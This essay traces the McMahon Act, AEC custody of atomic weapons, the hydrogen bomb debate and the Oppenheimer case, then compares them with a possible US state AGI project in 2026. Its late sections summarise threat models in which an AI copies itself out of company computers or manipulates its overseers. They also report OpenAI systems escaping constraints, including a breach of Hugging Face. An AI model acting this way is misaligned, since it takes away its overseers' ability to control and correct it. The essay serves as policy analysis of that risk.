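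The scientists' gains were mostly in the first three rows. The commissioners worked full time for a salary of $15,000, the same as the War Department had planned to pay its administrator. A general manager replaced the administrator and carried out the commission's instructions. The Act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise on scientific and technical matters, so scientists would no longer depend on a general's willingness to pass on their views. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

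The Act also addressed one of the omissions in the May–Johnson bill that had most alarmed the scientists. Any international arrangement on atomic energy that the Senate ratified as a treaty or Congress approved would override any conflicting part of the Act. Baruch had presented the American plan for international control about five weeks before the House vote, so the provision might still be used.

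On secrecy and penalties, the final Act was in some ways harsher than the bill the scientists had defeated. It allowed the death penalty, which the May–Johnson bill did not. *The President and the Bomb* counts the heavy punishments among the last-minute changes that thwarted some of the scientists' aims. But the Act itself defined which subjects were protected, whereas the May–Johnson bill had left that to the commission.

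### How restricted data works

In rewriting the bill, the committee replaced the old Section 9, on the dissemination of information, with a new Section 10, "Control of Information". Y-12 says, less exactly, that Congress dropped Section 9 entirely. The statement of purpose changed in the same way, from a promise of free dissemination in the December bill to a programme in the Act for the "control of scientific and technical information" that would still permit enough dissemination to encourage scientific progress.

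Section 10 created the category of restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and its use to produce power. The only exception was for data that the commission decided it could publish without harming the common defence and security. Because it included power, the rule extended well beyond bombs to the nuclear power industry, which many scientists hoped would justify their wartime work.

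The definition reversed the usual order of classification. Normally a document is unclassified until an official decides that its release would be harmful and marks it secret. Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, because of its subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* explains that it stays secret until the government decides to release it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", a phrase that doesn't appear in the Act.

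The Act's definition of restricted data applies wherever the information comes from. If a physicist with no government job or clearance worked out from published papers how to make a better bomb, her result would, on a literal reading, be restricted data as soon as she wrote it down. The wartime secrecy oath had bound only people who joined the project. The Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, a former Energy Department office, explains that Congress chose a statute over an executive order because a statute applies to all citizens and the information seemed to need that degree of enforcement.

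The Act's severe penalties for disclosure applied only to someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe the information would be used that way. A scientist who discussed reactor physics with a colleague might break the commission's rules and lose access to its laboratories without facing prison under those clauses. But "reason to believe" was vague enough to make a cautious person keep quiet, particularly a few months after the arrests in Canada.

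The Act kept some protection for open science. Its second principle for controlling information called for the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that scientific progress requires. Section 3(a) barred the commission from writing research contracts that prevented publication, unless the law already prohibited it. An early commission policy document in an archive run by ICAAD, a human-rights group, calls this provision unusual and treats the release of non-critical information as a duty. The Act therefore gave the commission a legal basis for releasing information generously, but it left the decision to officials, who would take more blame for releasing something dangerous than for withholding something harmless.

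According to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Act was the first American statute to set up a programme restricting information, and Congress had continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls. Groves lost the argument about who should run atomic energy, but a civilian agency inherited much of his secrecy system. As late as 1980, a House committee examined restricted data alongside secret patents and cryptography in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*.

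Secrecy also affected the drafting of the law. The Act prohibited any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain and Canada had joined the wartime project under agreements about sharing the technology, but the Senate had not seen the Quebec agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in 1943. The senators therefore decided how to treat the country's closest atomic partners without knowing what it had promised them. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement. He was being polite to a guest, and some law would surely have passed anyway.

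### What the scientists gave up

The scientists fought hardest over who would hold authority. They organised the campaign against Vandenberg's first amendment and opposed the House proposals to put military officers on the commission. They accepted the weaker Liaison Committee, and most of them did not object to government ownership of fissionable material, which international control would also have required.

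The information section aroused much less public protest, even though free exchange had been one of the scientists' original reasons for opposing the May–Johnson bill. This was partly because of the spy case, since nobody wanted to campaign against secrecy that spring. The scientists had also spent months telling the public that the danger was military control. Women's clubs and farmers' organisations could readily see why a board of officers was a threat, but restricted data would be in civilian hands, and the movement had no popular argument ready against civilian secrecy.

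Scientists could also reasonably think they had no better option. The May–Johnson bill had not passed, but its supporters still controlled the House Military Affairs Committee and could have revived it. If Congress had adjourned without passing any law, the Army would have kept running the plants and laboratories under its wartime authority. Recruitment and long-term research were already suffering from the uncertainty, as Oppenheimer had warned in October.

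The scientists could have held out for the December bill and let a bad compromise die, but that would have been a gamble on the next Congress. Republicans won both houses that November in an election where anti-communism was a prominent theme. A new law in 1947 would probably have given the Army more power without giving physicists more freedom to publish. Drueding calls the Act the movement's second political victory, and she is right on the question of who would run atomic energy. But the Act also imposed severe secrecy controls, and the scientists helped pass it only months after helping to stop another bill with severe controls at the end of 1945.

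## What civilian control changed and what it did not

The scientists had wanted more from the McMahon Act than a civilian commission. Many of them expected civilian officials to free research from wartime rules, limit bomb production and keep international control possible. The AEC took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and weapons on 1 January 1947, and by 1954 it had a record on all three aims.

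The Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman was David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Only one of the first five commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a physicist. Scientists had more of a voice on the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and whose members included Conant, Fermi and Glenn Seaborg. Most of them had been close to the wartime leadership. Seaborg was the only one who had signed the Franck Report, and Szilard had no post.

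### Who held the bombs

The Act left finished weapons with the AEC unless the president ordered otherwise, and the armed forces tried to change this almost at once. In November 1947 the Military Liaison Committee told Lilienthal that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs without custody of them.

The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the argument that followed over who should keep the weapons. General Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition in 1945, now led the joint military unit for atomic weapons. He said that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled or repaired, and that one chain of command should run from the president to the combat units. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. His scientists also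 learned how to improve the bombs by inspecting the stockpile.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked Truman to give the stockpile to the armed forces, and Truman refused. In July 1945 Truman had written in his diary that the target in Japan would be purely military, but he now said that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", according to Lilienthal's diary, quoted in *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb). He did not trust officers to treat the bomb differently from other weapons.

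Custody mattered because no law specified who could order an atomic attack. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the May–Johnson bill and was now secretary of the army, asked for a ruling. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might be able to act on their own initiative. That September the National Security Council reserved the decision for the president. Until then, Truman's control had depended largely on the military not having custody of the bombs.

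In practice the AEC's hold on the weapons was already weak. By 1950 soldiers did most of the work at its storage sites, and one site had about 500 military staff and eleven from the AEC. Bombs then had removable nuclear cores, so officials could store the cores separately. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman let the armed forces keep bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the AEC held the cores.

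In April 1951 Truman gave the Air Force complete weapons for the first time. It moved all nine to Guam. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had expected to give his view on any such request. He found out about this one indirectly and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. According to the Department of Defense, at least one commissioner thought by then that AEC custody was "an empty concept."

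Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, puts the arsenal at about 1,000 weapons when Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, with all but a few dozen in AEC custody. That June, Eisenhower approved sending cores to many of the overseas bases and ships that already held the weapons' other parts. Engineers later built weapons with the core sealed inside, so the AEC could no longer keep the cores separately. Military planners also wanted bombs ready within minutes. By January 1961 the armed forces held about 90 per cent of some 18,000 weapons.

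### The Joint Committee

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write legislation as well as investigate, which gave Congress its own authority over the field. Few other members of Congress could see the secret information the committee relied on, so they had little basis for challenging its decisions.

The scientists had good reason to welcome a committee of this kind, because nobody in Congress had properly supervised the Manhattan Project. But McMahon, who chaired the committee in 1946 and again from 1949 until his death in 1952, became one of the Senate's strongest advocates of a large arsenal. Bourke Hickenlooper, the Iowa Republican who chaired it in between, largely agreed with him. In 1949 Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and put the AEC through a summer of hearings.

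McMahon's change of emphasis shows why military control had been a poor guide to whether atomic energy would serve military purposes. He had kept officers off the commission because he wanted elected civilians in charge, and he still wanted that in 1949. But by then he had come to believe that the country's safety depended on atomic weapons, and the law he had sponsored put him in an excellent position to demand them.

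### How the arsenal grew

When Lilienthal briefed Truman on 3 April 1947, he gave the number of bombs aloud because it was too secret to write in the report. There were about thirteen, all unassembled, and no competent teams were available to assemble them. The number shocked Truman. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, except for the last column, which divides total yield by the number of weapons.

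| Year | Weapons | Total yield, megatons of TNT | Average yield, kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 59 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 62 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 199 |

Between 1946 and 1953 the number of weapons grew 130-fold and their total yield about 400-fold. Under Lilienthal, probably the most reluctant of its early chairmen, the AEC appears to have increased the arsenal thirteenfold in the two years before the first Soviet test in August 1949. This assumes that the Energy Department's figures count weapons on 30 June, the end of the fiscal year at the time, as the Defense Department's table does. The two departments' totals differ slightly.

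Lilienthal did question the military's demands. When a new list of requirements reached him in May 1949, he thought it arbitrary and saw no political or military analysis behind it. He hoped the AEC and the State Department would help decide how many weapons the country needed, but the Defense Department kept war planning to itself. He was not allowed to discuss targets, and the AEC's knowledge of production did not help him argue about them.

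It is hard to say exactly how much of the AEC's effort went into arms, because the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors could serve weapons or civilian research. But bombs took priority for uranium and plutonium, and the AEC built its new plants of the early 1950s to supply material for bombs. By 1954 the power reactor furthest along in development was for a submarine, and no American city yet got electricity from a nuclear power station. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), an official history of the AEC, describes an "inexorable shift" from hopes for the peaceful atom to the demands of national security. Hewlett and Duncan had full access to the AEC's files and worked for an agency that liked to advertise its peaceful work, so their judgement carries weight.

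Isidor Rabi, who advised Oppenheimer during the war and later sat on the General Advisory Committee, revisited Los Alamos for a television programme marking its fortieth anniversary. According to Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, he looked at building after building and said that they had never intended this.

### Advice on the hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee gave its most important advice after the Soviet test. Some physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. A fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, with no obvious upper limit.

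Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, while Seaborg was in Europe. The committee thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, though nobody could be sure without building and testing one (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The members expected the weapon to have some hundreds of times the power of existing bombs and to be able to devastate hundreds of square miles. They doubted that it would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs, and thought its use would go much further towards "exterminating civilian populations".

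All eight opposed an all-out programme but disagreed about the terms. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that the United States should never build the bomb. They argued that if the Russians built and used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its existing atomic stockpile, and that American restraint might set an example that limited war. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They thought such a pledge might work even without inspectors, because American instruments would probably detect another country's test.

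In June 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi had told Stimson that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. They now gave openly moral advice on a weapon that did not exist. Their role had changed as well as their opinions, since the law gave them an advisory position and the AEC had asked for their view. They still did not advocate disarmament, and the same report asked for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

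The commissioners passed the question to Truman in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the government's 1945 account of the project, advised against developing it. Dean and Lewis Strauss, a financier, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control. If that failed and the Defense Department agreed, they wanted to build the bomb. Dean argued that a public renunciation might hand the Soviet Union a monopoly and frighten Western Europe. The memorandum also warned Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that McMahon's committee was preparing to act.

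Nearly all of this took place in secret. Edwin Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, let slip on television in November that work on a superbomb was under way, but most physicists could not join the argument. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the AEC to continue work on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Four days later, too late to influence his decision, twelve physicists publicly asked for a promise that the country would never use the hydrogen bomb first.

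The committee's technical forecast was good. The first full test took place on 1 November 1952, three years after the report, and released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. It used a design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951, after the original idea ran into serious difficulties. The committee was also right to worry about radioactivity. Fallout from a test in March 1954 sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

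The committee's political advice is harder to judge. Herbert York, who had directed the second American weapons laboratory, nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that it had been basically correct. But Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and Andrei Sakharov, who led much of their design work, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as weakness. An American refusal to build one would probably not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fission bombs would very likely have been enough to deter its use, as the committee also claimed, and York's conclusion depends on this.

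### Clearances and research

The AEC funded research generously. Hewlett and Duncan report that by 1952 it was supporting hundreds of nuclear scientists in their own laboratories. It also paid for large particle accelerators, and physicists could publish most of what they learned from them. This was much closer to what the scientists had wanted in 1945 than the wartime system had been. At first, relations between the AEC and scientists were poor in some places. When the AEC gave the Oak Ridge laboratory to an industrial company to run, many scientists there thought this showed how little the Commission knew about managing research, and some talked of resigning.

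Freedom to publish did not protect people from investigation. The 1946 Act required the FBI to report on the character, associations and loyalty of anyone the AEC employed or allowed to see restricted data. In 1949 newspapers reported that a student on an AEC fellowship was an open Communist. His work was unclassified, but Congress responded by requiring FBI checks on every fellow.

In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The committee's chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, who had sat on the first Joint Committee, gave Condon no hearing. The AEC reviewed Condon's file and cleared him that July. He left for industry in 1951. In 1954 the Navy suspended a clearance he had just regained, and he gave up his job.

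Oppenheimer's case began in November 1953, when William Borden, a former executive director of the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and the AEC, now under Strauss, suspended his clearance. Most of the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives, which the Army had known about in 1943 and the AEC had considered in 1947. A new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

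A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer closely about the advice of October 1949. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear that its opposition was not permanent or unqualified. Robb then read him the statement that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer had to agree he had signed it.

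The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer in May, and the AEC voted four to one against him in June, with Smyth dissenting. Strauss's majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and denied that his views on the hydrogen bomb had counted. But any scientist could see that confidential advice, given at the government's request, had become evidence in a security case. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022.

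Groves overruled his own security officers to clear Oppenheimer in 1943, but later testified that he would not clear him under the 1946 Act. In 1943 he had been free to decide that the project's need for Oppenheimer outweighed any doubts about him. The civilian commission worked under a stricter law, and in Washington, where losing an argument about security could end an official's career.

### From Acheson–Lilienthal to Baruch

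Scientists helped write the first serious American plan for international control. In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, with Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy as members. Lilienthal led a board of five consultants that did most of the work. Oppenheimer, the board's only physicist, taught the others the subject and supplied many of the ideas.

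The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, though libraries catalogue it under Barnard (1946), after one of the consultants who wrote it. The consultants decided that inspection alone would fail, whereas Franck's committee had hoped that inspectors could watch the mines or account for the uranium. A single isotope-separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, and few able people would want the job. Inspectors would also fall behind the technology, and could not recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

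The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own or run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to plants making bomb material, and leave safer research to individual countries. The authority's staff would then know the technology as well as anyone trying to evade the rules. A government that opened its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules by doing so, so nobody would need to prove its intent. The United States would release its secrets in stages and could keep making bombs until a later stage.

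Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added automatic punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs. On 30 December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and by 1949 the AEC was telling Truman that the talks were at a stalemate.

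Oppenheimer thought Baruch's appointment had ruined the plan. The veto clause did give Gromyko an easy reason to object, but the original plan would also have required Stalin to admit foreign managers to Soviet mines while only the Americans had bombs, and he already had a crash programme of his own. The scientists got their ideas adopted as American policy, which was more than they had managed during the war, but their influence did not extend to the Soviet government's decision.

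### The break with Britain

The Act's ban on exchanges cut British scientists off from American work, an effect the campaigning scientists had not sought. The two countries had agreed at Quebec in 1943 that neither would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. The British government decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb, and tested one off Australia in October 1952.

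American officials tried to repair the damage. An informal arrangement of January 1948 allowed some exchange of information and cancelled Britain's right of consent. Later that year the AEC let Cyril Smith, a metallurgist on the General Advisory Committee, discuss plutonium on a visit to England, but withdrew permission when others in Washington objected. Talks on a broader partnership collapsed in early 1950 after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying. That December, Truman told the British prime minister only that he wished to keep him informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use.

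A law meant to guard American secrets until countries agreed on international control had therefore encouraged another country to build a bomb. Britain might have wanted one anyway, for status and because it doubted that American help would last, but losing that help removed its main reason to wait.

### Whether military control would have been worse

Defenders of the McMahon Act argue that a commission run by officers would have been bad for science and harder for civilians to supervise. The hydrogen bomb debate offers some support. The Act created the advisory committee that opposed the bomb, and a majority of commissioners sided with the committee. An Army administrator could have chosen advisers who agreed with him, and Truman might then have heard no official case against the weapon. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control of nuclear weapons, also traces the tradition of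 keeping the weapons out of military hands to the 1946 Act.

The evidence on research is weaker. The Navy set up an Office of Naval Research in 1946 and paid for much unclassified university physics, with few of the restrictions the scientists had feared. Military money could support open science when an agency chose to allow it. The AEC, though civilian, administered restricted data and revoked Oppenheimer's clearance. The attacks on scientists came mostly from Congress and the FBI, which would have had much the same power under either bill.

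The opposing view is that the Cold War would have produced much the same arsenal whoever ran the plants. Norris attributes the arsenal's growth to rivalry between the armed services, faith in technical superiority, and a definition of deterrence loose enough to justify almost any weapon. None of these depended on the AEC. The stockpile figures fit his account, since production rose quickly under a reluctant chairman and kept rising under his successors. Civilians also made the largest decisions. Truman, pressed by McMahon, approved the hydrogen bomb against the advice of most of the AEC's commissioners.

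The arsenal stayed below what officers wanted. In 1956 and 1957 General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, almost five times the whole country's peak stockpile in 1967. But budgets and production capacity explain most of that gap, and Congress and the president would have controlled both under the May–Johnson bill too. A military commission might have expanded production a little sooner after 1947, though existing plants and bomb designs would have limited the increase. The second view is therefore more convincing on the size of the arsenal.

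It is less convincing on who could use the bombs. Truman had stopped the atomic bombing on 10 August 1945, when the Army held every weapon, so he did not need the AEC to assert his authority. But under the May–Johnson bill the armed forces might well have had the bombs from the beginning, and during the Berlin blockade Truman would have had to order his generals to give them up, whereas under the McMahon Act he only had to refuse Forrestal's request for them.

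## How far the case resembles a state AGI project

A state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is still only a proposal in the United States. In December 2026 private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own the country's most capable AI systems and decide what to build next. In a state project, the government would own or direct that work. A comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore has to cover both the companies as they are now and a programme that a president or Congress might create.

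### What the government controls in December 2026

The best-known proposal for a state AGI project came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's 2024 report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Congress has not created such a program.

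Officials have since used the Manhattan Project's name for other AI efforts. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted in Banyan Hill, *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*). But the mission is meant to use AI in scientific research, and it leaves the AI companies in private hands.

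On 29 September 2026 the heads of the leading companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Clayton's group will review the risks and the ways companies report breaches, and recommend better federal responses under existing powers. It has 120 days to report, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

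November's changes were smaller. The Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but kept the same programmes (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*). None of these steps gives the government ownership of a leading AI company or a new power to stop one from training a model.

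The US government may yet become a part-owner of the leading AI laboratories. Trump told *Time* that he would not nationalise them but might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tgcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* says that OpenAI had discussed offering the government 5 per cent. The government already owns about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in the company without any say over its research, and might make it more reluctant to regulate the company. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

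The elections of 3 November may matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. The podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding rules and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on Wiblin's count even a united Democratic party would need 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The journalist Shakeel Hashim is more hopeful, predicting that a bill on the most advanced models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026).

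### Arguments over state ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, he says, regulators would block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He is also appalled that researchers keep building a technology that some of them think could kill everyone.

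Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls hard nationalisation, and a softer kind in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits, which would include Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies. Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition makes such choices better. He would address the dangers through general regulations and broad taxes.

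Thierer's argument about innovation will not persuade people who want AI development to slow down. Ackerman's argument has a different problem, which is that distrust of the companies is not evidence that a government would be more careful. The American government owned the atomic bomb project from the start and still built the bomb as fast as it could.

### What a takeover would make more alike

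In 1945 the Army paid for the whole Manhattan Project, including the sites that a university or DuPont ran. Joseph Rotblat could leave Los Alamos, but he could not take the same work to a rival laboratory or tell his colleagues why he was going. AI researchers today can move between companies or resign in public. Ackerman reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Wiblin ranks Coxon's resignation among the events that most increased support in Congress for action.

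A president might be able to change this without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel firms to accept contracts that national defence requires and direct the supply of scarce materials and services. The government could take most of the advanced computing hardware for its own project, which would make large training runs impossible anywhere else. The companies would keep their shareholders and employees but work to the government's orders, much as DuPont did at Hanford. It is disputed whether the Act would allow this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

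Another difference is that several of the companies' own leaders are asking for limits. In 1945 the managers of the bomb project wanted to finish it, and most of the pressure for restraint came from people below them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block the training or release of a model. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence that same day. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to impose costs that only large companies could afford. Sacks may be right about some of the motives, but Groves never asked Congress to give the government power to stop his project. The head of a state project would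 answer to officials like Clayton, who said in October that "the risk of not being first is high". A director who wanted to slow down would have to persuade superiors whose stated aim was to win.

The public also knows far more about AI than it knew about the bomb before Hiroshima. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Newsroom America reports that voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. But people outside the AI companies still don't know which models are in training, how much computing power those models use, or whether anyone has withheld any safety test results because they were so bad. Wiblin wants Congress to make company staff answer such questions under oath. In this respect December 2026 is closer to October 1945 than to the months before Hiroshima, since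 everyone knows the technology exists but few can check what its builders say about it.

The law allows AI researchers to say much more than wartime physicists could. Manhattan Project staff risked prosecution under the Espionage Act if they broke their secrecy oath, so James Franck could not have warned a newspaper about the bomb in June 1945. Employees of AI companies are mostly bound by contracts and trade-secret law, and telling a reporter about a failed safety test would usually risk a job or a lawsuit. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their employers' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

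No American law makes AI research secret from the moment it exists, as the 1946 Act did for atomic data. But the government can classify work that it owns or controls, so a state project could bring back much of the wartime system without new legislation. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers and a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative would raise an anonymous employee's complaint and somebody would have to resolve it. The Met Lab's scientists could send papers to their superiors, but nobody had to answer them.

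The supply of experts is harder to compare, because nobody has a reliable count for either case. Far more people work on AI today than worked on fission in 1945, and they are spread across several companies and countries, so a government could replace most of them more easily. Even for the physicists, scarcity brought limited power. Groves overruled his own security officers because he needed Oppenheimer, but by the time scientists at Chicago's Met Lab protested, the Army already had most of what it wanted from the lab. AI researchers could lose their influence in a similar way, as Wiblin cites growing evidence that AI systems may be able to do all AI research themselves as soon as 2027. If so, a project's managers would have the least need for human researchers when the most dangerous systems were close to being built.

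### What would stay different

AI would still differ from the bomb under state ownership. The first test of an atomic bomb came three weeks before Hiroshima, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, and people disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI. Critics of AI therefore get new evidence regularly and can campaign again if they fail. But AI has no single event like the bomb's first use, which Franck's committee could ask the government to delay or carry out differently.

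The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the atomic arsenal also grew in steps after 1945, and AI might not keep advancing gradually. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that new abilities sometimes surprise a model's developers, and that a sudden jump could create risks with little notice.

The largest difference is the source of the danger. An atomic bomb can go off by accident, but it has no aims, and in 1945 the dissenters worried about what governments would do with it. People could use AI to cause great harm too, such as by designing biological weapons or attacking power grids. But many researchers also fear that an advanced system might act against its developers' wishes. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a powerful enough model might copy itself out of the company's computers, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research until nobody could follow it. Any of this could happen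 during training or internal use, before anyone decided to release the model.

There is already some evidence that AI systems can get out of control, though so far on a much smaller scale. Khaleej Times describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, beginning in July with a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents show that people can lose control of a system before deciding how to use it, though not that a future system would try to take power.

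Clayton argues that being first will help the United States deal with the risks of AI. The first country to build the bomb at least had a weapon that would not act on its own. With AGI, the argument depends on developers being able to control what they build, and there is little scientific agreement on how hard that will be. If they can't, an American system could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. The closest wartime parallel was the fear that a fission explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos could check that with calculations before the Trinity test, but nobody can yet do the same for AGI.

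The time available for decisions also differs. More than six and a half years separated the discovery of fission from Hiroshima, but Compton delivered the Franck Report only 55 days before the bombing. People have been warning publicly about advanced AI for years, so the general alarm has come earlier, but a specific warning might leave much less time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency reporting system modelled on the one that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. That system cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

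Amodei would create more time by legally requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. That is only slightly longer than the Chicago scientists had, and officials had already settled their advice on using the bomb before the Franck Report arrived. A pause of that length would help only if the people in charge had not yet decided.

### Comparing the institutions instead

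*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. They cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software with many ordinary uses, that private companies dominate it, and that inspectors would struggle to detect it. They add that governments do not agree on AI's dangers the way they agreed on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

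Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the research doesn't depend on a close resemblance. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence and adapt them to rivals who could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others study a nuclear institution to learn why a copy of it for AI would fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can account for uranium and plutonium, but software contains no such material to track. Advanced chips are the nearest substitute, so several of the works focus on controlling them.

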